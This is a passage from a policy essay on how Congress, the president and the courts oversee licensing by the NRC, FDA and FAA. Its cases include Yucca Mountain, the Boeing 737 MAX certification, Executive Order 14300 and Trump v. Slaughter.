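| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946–1977) | A few senior members | Yes, through pressure and publicity |
| Legislative veto (until 1983) | One or both chambers, without the president | Yes, where a statute allowed it |
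| Congressional Review Act | Both chambers and the president | Not as written, though Congress has stretched it |
| Confirmation | The Senate | Only by bargaining over a nominee |
| Appropriations | Both chambers and the president, every year | Yes, by forbidding the agency to spend money on it |
| Deadlines and user fees | Both chambers and the president | They affect when the agency decides, not what |

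The Joint Committee conducted police-patrol oversight with unusual powers. It had nine members from each chamber and could send bills to both, and the law required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". Senator Anderson, its chairman, saw the advice on the Fermi reactor that the AEC kept from the public. But the committee was also one of nuclear power's keenest promoters. Anderson came from New, Mexico, home of the Los Alamos laboratory, and Henry Jackson and Albert Gore Sr. represented Washington and Tennessee, which had large atomic plants. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several others. That made the overseers harder to capture, but left nobody in Congress who knew the subject as well.

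The legislative veto let Congress delegate a decision and keep the right to cancel it. In 1980, elected legislators used it to vote openly on a single nuclear licence. The NRC had refused to license a shipment of uranium fuel to India's Tarapur reactors because India would not open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, and President Carter overruled the commission. A 1978 law let Congress block him if both chambers objected. The House objected by 298 votes to 98, but the Senate sided with Carter by 48 to 46, and the fuel went to India.

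The Supreme Court ended that arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country. The House cancelled the decision for him and five others without a debate or a recorded vote. By seven votes to two, the Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White, dissenting, warned that the ruling endangered veto clauses in nearly 200 statutes. Without them, he argued, Congress would have to choose between hopelessly detailed laws and unchecked agencies. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result for a narrower reason that matters for licensing, which was that he thought the House had acted as a court by judging whether particular people met a legal test, without giving them a hearing. The Tarapur vote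 was less troubling on that ground, because it was more about foreign policy than about one applicant's rights.

In 1996 Congress partly replaced the legislative veto with the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must send Congress their new rules, and for a limited period a simple majority in each chamber can cancel one without facing a Senate filibuster. To satisfy *Chadha*, the president must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto. After a rule is cancelled, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a new law permits it. The Act excludes rules "of particular applicability", so it probably does not cover the approval of a single drug or reactor.

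In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act against something close to a licence, the federal waiver California needs before it can enforce its own vehicle emission standards. The Government Accountability Office had concluded that such a waiver was an order in a particular case, not a rule, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. Republican majorities voted to cancel three waivers anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June. A future majority could treat a reactor licence the same way. At least voters could see who had cancelled it, but the applicant would have had none of the protection Powell wanted.

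### A nominee and the products she would have judged

The Senate cannot vote on a drug, but it can ask a nominee to lead the FDA how they would handle one. In August 2026 President Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a doctor and White House adviser, to lead the agency. Republicans held 12 of the 23 seats on the Senate health committee, and she needed all 12 Republican votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). Cassidy called her support for splitting up combined childhood vaccines "almost disqualifying". The Straits Times' *White House pulls FDA chief nominee Heidi Overton before hearing, Axios says* (2026) reports that Susan Collins objected to the FDA's approval of fruit-flavoured vapes and that Lisa Murkowski worried about its approach to mifepristone.

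The White House withdrew the nomination on 17 November, the day before the committee was due to vote. An unnamed official told Axios that Overton lacked support in Congress. Cassidy said Overton would have had the votes, and that the administration dropped her because anti-abortion Republicans wanted promises on "life issues" that it would not make. He didn't specify the promises, but the FDA was then reviewing mifepristone's safety. If the promises concerned mifepristone, a handful of senators were trying to privately settle a question that the drug law leaves to the agency's scientists.

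The senators did not get the promises they wanted, and for now the Senate has no say over who runs the FDA. It can reject a nominee, but it can't make the president send a better one. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that Sara Brenner would become acting commissioner, a post that needs no Senate vote. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the agency to have no confirmed head for the rest of Trump's term.

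### What money can forbid

Appropriations give Congress more precise control. Each year's spending law sets how much tax money the FDA receives and how much it may collect in fees, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* explains. The law can also forbid particular work. Since December 2015, a clause in these laws has blocked trials that would start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo. Because a trial may begin if the FDA does not object in time, the clause bars officials from acknowledging such an application and treats it as never received.

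The ban blocks every application of one kind, including any the FDA's reviewers would have found safe. Its opponents can at least identify it and seek its repeal, and Congress must renew it with each spending law. Still, few members read every clause of a spending bill, and hardly any would shut down part of the government over this one.

The tools Congress can best use on single products tend to leave the weakest public record. A resolution under the Congressional Review Act records every member's vote, but it is meant for general rules. Confirmation bargaining and committee pressure can affect one drug or reactor without a vote. Kagan worried about a president choosing which company gets a licence. That concern seems at least as strong when a committee chairman does it, since most Americans cannot vote against him.

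### Yucca Mountain

Congress came closest to making a licensing decision itself when it dealt with nuclear waste. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 told the Department of Energy to compare possible burial sites. By 1987 the department had three finalists, in Nevada, Texas and Washington State. The Speaker of the House was from Texas, and the House majority leader was from Washington State. In December 1987 Congress ordered the department to study only the Nevada site, Yucca Mountain.

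The 1982 Act let a state object to a site, but Congress could override the objection. Nevada objected in 2002, and Congress overrode the objection, with a House vote of 306 to 117. Under the transmission-belt theory, hardly any hazardous facility has had a stronger mandate. But the people who would live beside the waste had opposed it through their elected governor, and a majority from other states overruled them.

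The department applied to the NRC for a construction licence in 2008. The law required the commission to consider the application and approve or refuse it within three years, or four if necessary. President Obama had promised to end the project, and Harry Reid of Nevada led the Senate. In 2010 the department tried to withdraw the application. An NRC licensing board ruled that it could not. The commission's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, who had once worked for Reid, had the staff wind down the review anyway, and the deadline passed without a decision.

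Aiken County, South Carolina, where nuclear waste was waiting at a federal site, asked the D.C. Circuit to order the NRC to resume its review. Two states and others joined the case. The court waited a year to see whether Congress would change its instructions, but Congress did not. In August 2013, in *In re Aiken County*, the court ruled two to one for the county. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that neither a president nor an agency may ignore a statutory command because of a policy disagreement. The NRC argued that Congress was unlikely to provide enough money to finish, but Kavanaugh answered that the agency still had at least $11.1 million for the review and that a guess about future budgets could not excuse it from following the law.

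Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought that sum too small to achieve anything useful. He was partly right. The staff did finish its safety report in January 2015, and found that the design met most of the requirements but that the department still lacked the necessary rights to land and water. However, the hearings required next would have cost far more. Congress has neither paid for them nor repealed the requirement to decide, and the NRC has still not approved or refused the licence.

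## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer

Congress delegates the approval of aircraft to the FAA, which delegates much of the checking to the companies that build them. The law allows the agency to let a qualified private person do the examination, testing and inspection needed to issue a certificate. In 2005 the FAA reorganized this practice as Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays the employees in its unit and controls their careers, but they are supposed to represent the government when they check designs.

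A company that wants approval for a design submits plans for showing that the design meets each safety rule. The FAA decides which findings of compliance its own engineers will make and which it will leave to the company's unit. Once the findings are made, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design. Each aircraft built to the design also needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can let the company issue.

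The FAA delegates partly because it has too few staff. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA also delegates because engineers who have spent years on a control system know it better than any visiting inspector, and a bigger budget would not change that. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate too.

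### How MCAS grew

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, changed how the aircraft handled. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. This software could push the nose down without a command from the pilot by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. It did so when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

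Boeing had a financial reason to make the software sound minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator, and Southwest had ordered 200. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function called speed trim, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting MCAS as new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

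MCAS was originally meant for unusual high-speed turns. After test flights revealed poor handling near a stall at low speed, two senior managers approved a more powerful version on 30 March 2016. It could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 before. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

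The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and later delegated more. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own engineers, but later also delegated those. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several documents and had not updated the certification plans to cover its use at low speed. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

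House investigators, the international team and the transport department's inspector general later pieced together who had known what.

| Fact about MCAS | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| It relied on one sensor | An FAA representative at Boeing asked about this in 2015; the chief project engineer did not know it in 2016 | The certification documents would not have made it clear |
| It could activate repeatedly | A representative raised this in June 2016; colleagues dismissed the concern | The representative did not tell the agency |
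| A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic" | At least four representatives knew, and six internal documents recorded it | Investigators found no evidence that anyone told the agency |
| It became more powerful in 2016 | Two senior managers approved the change | Flight-test staff knew; key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not |

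The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. The more powerful version of MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would have stopped it after about 1.1 degrees. A pilot who took ten seconds would have let it move the full 2.5 degrees.

### The crashes and the inquiries

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred the day before, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. After the crash the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling a stabilizer that moves on its own, but it let the MAX keep flying. On 10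 March 2019 another false sensor reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

American voters share the risks of the aircraft the FAA certifies, including the MAX, but most of the 346 people who died were not American and could not vote in US elections. Only eight of the people on the Ethiopian flight were US citizens.

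The MAX returned to service in the United States after 20 months. FAA (2021) lists the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. The new software compares both sensors and activates only once per event.

The inquiries agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about delegation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the delegation "excessive" and accused the FAA of regulatory capture. Its staff cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding FAA representatives at the company reported "undue pressure". They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. The 787 decision is better evidence of capture than the approval of MCAS, because the FAA didn't understand the danger of MCAS and so could not have knowingly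 favoured Boeing over passengers when approving it.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the extent of delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, provided the agency stays engaged. Its members were more concerned about inexperienced FAA engineers and a rule that let Boeing assess changes piecemeal, without having to analyse how every change affected the whole aircraft. The MAX was the twelfth variation on a design the FAA had approved in 1967.

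The inspector general reported in February 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. According to AVweb, he found that gaps in the FAA's guidance still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* adds that it was unclear whether the FAA could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of his recommendations. The House staff had already argued that the system was flawed if an aircraft could meet the rules and crash twice in five months.

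### Would government engineers have caught it?

The decision on pilot training is the best evidence that poor disclosure would have misled government engineers too. The FAA never delegated that decision. Its own officials ruled that pilots moving from the previous 737 did not need simulator training, and the international team found that those officials were not fully aware of MCAS at the time. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived them. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

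FAA engineers can also miss a danger in documents they do review. Two batteries on Boeing 787s overheated in January 2013. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA's reviewers had missed this omission.

But the weakness in MCAS was fairly easy to spot. In 2015, a Boeing employee representing the FAA had asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and a government engineer with enough time would probably have asked the same question. The FAA lost its best opportunity to ask when it delegated the safety documents. The international team believed that Boeing would likely have made the design safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS.

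Poor disclosure explains the training decision well, but delegation better explains why nobody outside Boeing seriously examined the safety analysis. Delegation also made it easier for Boeing to keep quiet, because the people who knew the most had to take their questions to colleagues first. Boeing's in-house experts identified the problems with MCAS, as supporters of delegation promise they will, but nobody made sure that the FAA heard about them.

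Supporters can also point to a strong safety record. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and American airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. The MAX had two fatal crashes within several hundred thousand flights, while at the worldwide rate two would be expected in 5 to 6 million. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people, but the causes lay in air traffic control and the helicopter's flight, not in the FAA's certification of the airliner.

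Aviation's safety record is a good argument for some delegation, since the FAA relied on company engineers for decades before ODA. It is a weaker argument for delegation as Boeing practiced it, because the FAA used to appoint individual engineers who dealt with the agency directly, whereas under ODA the company chose them and managed their work. The international team found that layers of Boeing procedure made it harder for these engineers to speak freely to FAA engineers. Aviation is also safe because investigators publish the cause of a crash and regulators can then order changes to every similar aircraft, but this corrects certification mistakes only after people have died.

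### The 2020 Act and the missing bolts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 as part of a spending law. Several of its provisions respond directly to MCAS:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. Boeing had not been required to share the 10-second test result.
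- The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.
- The FAA must approve new members of a company's unit and give them advisers from its own staff. The company may not pressure them or stop them from contacting the agency.

The Act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying new airliners that lacked a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. The FAA had exempted the MAX from a similar requirement, partly because of the cost. Two MAX models were still uncertified as the deadline approached, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them in another spending law, on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

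On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 above Oregon, but nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair without recording the removal, and had reinstalled it without its four bolts. The safety board blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and said that ineffective FAA enforcement and auditing had contributed.

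This accident is hard to blame on delegated certification. The FAA had taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so the agency itself had certified this aircraft. By the time Boeing finished the plane, an interior wall covered the place where the bolts belonged, so a final inspection could not have revealed that they were missing. The month after the accident, an expert panel required by the 2020 Act reported that Boeing's reorganization of its ODA unit still left room for retaliation against members who raised concerns.

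The FAA has since returned to Boeing, in stages, the power to issue those certificates. In 2022, it had also taken back that power for the 787 because of production problems. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l’autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026), Boeing could again certify some aircraft of both types from 29 September 2025, alternating weeks with the agency. FAA (2026) announced that eight months of comparable findings justified letting Boeing certify all of them from 20 July 2026. The agency had already renewed Boeing's wider ODA authority for three years in May 2025.

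Alternating weeks between Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's is a sensible test of whether Boeing's are more lenient. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results, and inspectors from both sides could miss the same hidden defect. The test also covered only finished aircraft, so it does not show whether Boeing's unit would report a dangerous design. Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, says inspectors can now spend more time earlier in production. That is a good use of their time, because an inspector present when workers closed the panel could have seen that the bolts were missing.

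### What a licensor has to check itself

The FAA kept the final decision on the MAX, as the Supreme Court requires of agencies that take private advice, and issued the plane's type certificate in March 2017. But key FAA officials did not know how the software worked, so the agency's approval protected the public much less than it appeared to.

A licensor can accept some of a manufacturer's tests without repeating them, but it needs to decide for itself which parts of a product are new or dangerous, because that determines what it examines. Boeing described MCAS as an addition to speed trim, and this influenced how closely the FAA looked at it. A licensor also needs enough expertise to challenge the assumptions behind a safety case. The FAA could have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, triggered MCAS without warning and timed their responses. This would have required access to Boeing's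 equipment and a few specialists, far fewer than the 10,000 extra employees Elwell mentioned.

The agency must also be able to reopen its review when the design changes, and to hear from company engineers without their managers present. Once production starts, the agency needs to inspect some of the work before later assembly covers it, and compare what it finds with the factory's records. Company employees can do most of the remaining checks, as long as the agency repeats a sample of them that the company cannot predict. If the agency has too few experts to do even that, it should delay the licence until it has enough.

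## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission under presidential direction

When Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it designed the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission so that no president could take it over quickly. The president nominates five commissioners for the Senate to confirm, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. They serve five-year terms, one of which ends each summer, so if nobody leaves early, a new president doesn't have a majority of appointees until the third summer in office. Under *42 USC 5841*, the president may remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

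The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that fixed terms seem to protect officials more reliably when Congress combines them with a removal rule of this kind. Presidents still had other ways to influence the NRC. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* points out that presidents choose the chairman from among the commissioners and that their budget office must approve the agency's budget.

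### The complaint about slow licensing

President Trump set out his case against the NRC in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on 23 May 2025. By his count, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of those it authorized after that have entered commercial operation. He complained that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, takes too long and tries to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost.

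Those numbers don't show that the NRC was the main obstacle. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 new reactors, but companies completed only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Licensing those two took about four years, while building them took more than eleven and cost over $30 billion. The complaint against the NRC is stronger for new designs. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its first application, and the NRC took six years to certify the design. Delays also harm people, because coal and gas plants keep polluting the air in the meantime.

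The safety argument for the 1974 design is that a reactor may run for 60 years or more, while the president who wants it opened serves for eight at most. A commissioner with a protected job can refuse a plant that the White House wants, and members from the other party can publish their objections. But American airlines have an excellent safety record even though the president can dismiss the head of the FAA. Representative Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, therefore goes too far when he calls insulation from presidents "the only way" to keep the public safe, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025).

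### What Congress had already changed

Congress had begun to deal with slow licensing before Trump's order. In the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, it told the NRC to publish schedules for its reviews and to write rules suited to new kinds of reactor by the end of 2027. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered fees for companies with advanced designs. The House passed it 393 to 13 and the Senate 88 to 2.

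The 2024 Act also made the NRC add to its mission statement that licensing should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. Congress required the mission to stay consistent with adequate protection of the public. In his order, Trump quoted the words about efficiency and left out this requirement.

### Executive Order 14300

Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and on applications to keep existing reactors running within a year. Caps on hourly fees would enforce these deadlines, so the agency would lose income if a review ran late. An application would not be approved by default if the NRC missed the deadline, as a drug could be before 1962. But if Carpenter and colleagues are right about the FDA's deadlines, reviewers may still rush the end of their reviews.

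He also gave the NRC nine months to propose a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish it. The agency was to work with the White House budget office and DOGE, the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk had led. By May 2026 it had planned 27 new rules, finished five and proposed seven, according to NRC (2026), so it had missed the nine-month deadline for most of them. On 1 July it proposed a 553-page rewrite of how companies license, build and run reactors, which POWER's *Executive Order 14300* says may be the most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation.

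Trump's order told the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power, alongside safety, when it licenses reactors. Under the D.C. Circuit's 1987 backfitting ruling, the NRC cannot consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The order applies only so far as the law allows, so the commissioners must keep economic benefits out of that decision too, though outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they have.

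The other instruction concerns radiation. The NRC assumes that any dose raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, which scientists call the linear no-threshold model. It therefore asks plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Trump told the NRC to reconsider both the model and this standard, but he had already written that the model lacks a "sound scientific basis". The evidence for the model is stronger than he suggested. In the *BMJ* in 2023, David Richardson and colleagues reported on about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. The workers' death rate from solid cancers rose by about 52% per gray of radiation. At that rate, ten milligray, roughly what an American gets from natural sources in three years, would raise the death rate by about half a percent.

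Scientists still argue about whether the model holds at very low doses. A president may fairly influence how much to spend on avoiding a tiny risk, because that is a value judgment. But even Kagan would have left the scientific question of whether the risk exists to the agency's experts.

### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

Three weeks after signing the order, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman whose term ran until 2029. E&E News' *White House fires NRC commissioner* reports that a note from the White House personnel office dismissed him effective immediately. The White House gave no cause under the statute. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* notes that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Trump had first nominated Hanson in 2020.

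A White House spokesperson said organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Some supporters of nuclear power disagreed. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body, warned that arbitrary removals create uncertainty that could delay new reactors. The Breakthrough Institute, which wants faster licensing, said the NRC needed all five members to carry out the president's orders on time.

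The rowing comparison suits a cabinet department better than a commission that judges safety evidence. Congress gave the commission five members partly so that any one of them could object, and the public has much less reason to trust their agreement if they fear dismissal.

### The new rules

The NRC finished its new licensing framework, Part 53, in March 2026. Its older rules assume that ordinary water cools the reactor, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 applies to any technology and lets a company complete licensing in stages. Congress had required the rule in 2019, and the agency had published a draft in October 2024, before Trump returned to office, although a press release, NRC (2026), linked the rule to Trump's order. Part 53 has the best democratic backing of all the new rules, because Congress asked for it and the public had time to comment.

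Over the same period the NRC gave TerraPower a construction permit for a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Like the Fermi reactor, it uses fast neutrons and liquid sodium. TerraPower must still apply for an operating licence, so the NRC has yet to make the second decision that Justice Brennan relied on in 1961.

Other rules came from the president's instruction to "streamline" public hearings. In April 2026 the NRC stopped requiring officials to make environmental findings at mandatory hearings on new reactors, a duty the AEC had accepted after losing the Calvert Cliffs case. *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (NRC, 2026) argues that the court only required hearings to treat environmental harm in the same way as safety, and that since NRC rules no longer demanded specific safety findings at these hearings, they need not demand environmental ones. The NRC classed the change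 as procedural and did not ask for public comment. Its legal argument is plausible, but the change removes a check that operated even when no opponent took part.

On 3 November the agency published new rules for contested hearings, in which someone opposes a licence. The rules apply to cases it announces from 3 December. The agency expects to finish hearings on most new reactors within about 11 to 13.5 months, and the simplest cases in under six. After a set date, an opponent who raises a new issue must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. NRC staff no longer have to give the parties a hearing file, and opponents must name the legal requirement they think an application fails to meet.

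The NRC had also proposed to limit which non-lawyers could represent opponents, and to make opponents argue their whole case before it decided whether to hear them. It dropped both ideas after taking comments, according to the National Law Review. It did not change the rules on standing. Neighbours can still get a hearing, but they now have less time to prepare and fewer documents to work from, while the company has usually been working on its application for years.

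A rule published on 17 November would also limit the safeguards committee, whose public reports Congress required after the Fermi dispute, to the reviews the NRC thinks the law requires. The committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the agency's safety research, and it would lose its power to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA.

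The NRC estimates that the change will save less than $400,000 a year, out of a budget of nearly $1 billion. The committee will still review new reactors, and its chairman supports the rule. But advisers who mostly answer the agency's questions are less likely to raise issues the agency would rather avoid.

### The route through the Energy and War departments

On the day he signed the NRC order, Trump signed another that moves test reactors under the Department of Energy. Companies build these reactors to prove a design and don't sell power from them. The order also started a pilot programme for test reactors outside the national laboratories, according to the State of Oklahoma's *Executive Order 14301*. The NRC is then supposed to quickly approve designs that the Energy Department or the Defense Department, which Trump has renamed the Department of War, has tested successfully. Its reviewers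 may consider only risks from the new use, not those the department has already addressed. The NRC proposed a rule to do this in spring 2026.

It makes sense for the NRC to use the test results, because a year of operation can reveal faults that no calculation would. Harvey Brooks worried in 1956 that the Fermi reactor had no prototype. Accepting the Energy Department's conclusions about the test results is riskier, because the department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear power. If the NRC may not reopen the department's judgments, an agency that wants the reactor built will again make part of each safety decision.

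### Bills in the House

In November 2026 the House passed six nuclear bills, as *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) describes. One would write the safeguards committee's smaller role into law. Another would let the NRC skip the hearing on certain licences if no affected person asked for one. This bill would rely on a capable opponent coming forward, which Judge Wright had thought unrealistic to expect in every case.

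The House voted 394 to 3 for a third bill, which would let companies start building uranium enrichment plants at their own risk before they have a licence. Justice Douglas objected to a similar arrangement at the Fermi reactor. The House also passed a fuel-recycling bill by 397 to 2, and voted to raise some NRC salaries and to make the Energy Department publish more of its nuclear authorizations. Publishing more of them would partly address the concern about approvals outside the NRC. The Senate must also pass these measures before they can become law.

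| Change | Who decided | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review schedules (2019); lower fees and an "efficient" mission (2024) | Congress | In force |
| Part 53 licensing rules | Congress required them; the NRC wrote them | Final |
| 18-month deadlines and rewriting of the regulations | President | NRC carrying them out |
| Dismissal of Hanson | President | Done |
| Faster contested hearings | President ordered; the NRC wrote the rule | Apply from 3 December |
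| Smaller role for the safeguards committee | President ordered; the NRC wrote the rule | Due on 1 February 2027 |
| Limited review of designs tested by the Energy or War departments | President ordered; the NRC proposed the rule | Not confirmed as final |
| November bills | House only | Awaiting the Senate |

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*

When Trump dismissed Hanson, the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* still allowed Congress to protect members of some commissions from being fired without cause. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In March 2025 Trump had fired the FTC's two Democrats, saying their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

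In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so the president must be free to dismiss the officers who use it. He counted the FTC's work of writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them as executive power. He also argued on democratic grounds that people can know "whom to blame" for bad government only if one elected person is in charge.

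Roberts quoted Kagan's 2001 article to show that agencies free of presidential control tend to fall under Congress's influence. Kagan, now a justice, joined the dissent. Her article had accepted that Congress could limit presidential control.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed nuclear energy first among the subjects that Congress and earlier presidents had agreed to keep at a distance from party politics. She argued that the other safeguards fail without protection from removal, because a president can get around a limit on party membership by firing everyone from the other party, and can end a fixed term on any day. Hanson's dismissal, four years before his term was due to end, supports her point about fixed terms.

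Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared part of this worry. Congress may have given commissions so much power only because it thought presidents would not control them. A president can veto any bill that takes the power back, so Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to undo a delegation it made by simple majority. Gorsuch wants courts to respond by enforcing stricter limits on delegation.

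On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, it voted five to four against letting Trump remove Lisa Cook from the bank's board over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The majority relied on a tradition of independent central banking dating back to the first Bank of the United States. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) stresses that the ruling is interim. Trump may try again if he gives Cook notice and a chance to respond.

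Reactor licensing has no eighteenth-century precedent, so the NRC cannot easily use the exception made for the central bank. But the practical reason for an independent central bank applies quite well to the NRC. Presidents can gain from cheap credit before an election and leave the inflation to a successor. They can also gain from a quick reactor licence and leave the risk of an accident to a successor.

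Lawyers differ in how confidently they apply the ruling to the NRC. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) states that it covers the NRC by extension. DLA Piper says only that the NRC's protection "may be vulnerable". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court ruled only on FTC commissioners, but describes similar protections elsewhere as on "precarious legal footing".

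The cautious reading of the Court's decision is correct, but the outcome will probably match the bolder one. The NRC also writes binding rules, decides cases and fines companies, and it is hard to see how a judge could call that anything but executive power under Roberts's definition. It is unclear whether the limit of three members from one party survives, but even if it does, a president could leave the other seats empty.

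### Priority vouchers at the FDA

The FDA shows what closer political direction of individual products can look like, because the president could always dismiss its single head. In June 2025 it announced national priority vouchers, which promised companies a decision in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. A company could qualify by serving a national priority, such as making drugs in the United States or lowering their price. Congress had created other voucher schemes for drugs, but the FDA set this one up itself.

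In October 2025 the agency named nine drugs to receive vouchers, and by the end of the year it had chosen 18. Two obesity drugs received vouchers in November, on the same day Trump announced price agreements with their makers, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk. A council that included political appointees took part in the reviews, which career scientists would normally finish themselves.

Sanofi's Tzield, a treatment for type 1 diabetes, was among the first nine drugs given vouchers, and the company sought approval for its use in newly diagnosed patients. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the FDA had postponed its decision because of safety concerns, including a patient's death. The delay suggests that reviewers could still slow a favoured drug. Later reports said the government had shelved the voucher scheme, but the Department of Health and Human Services denied this.

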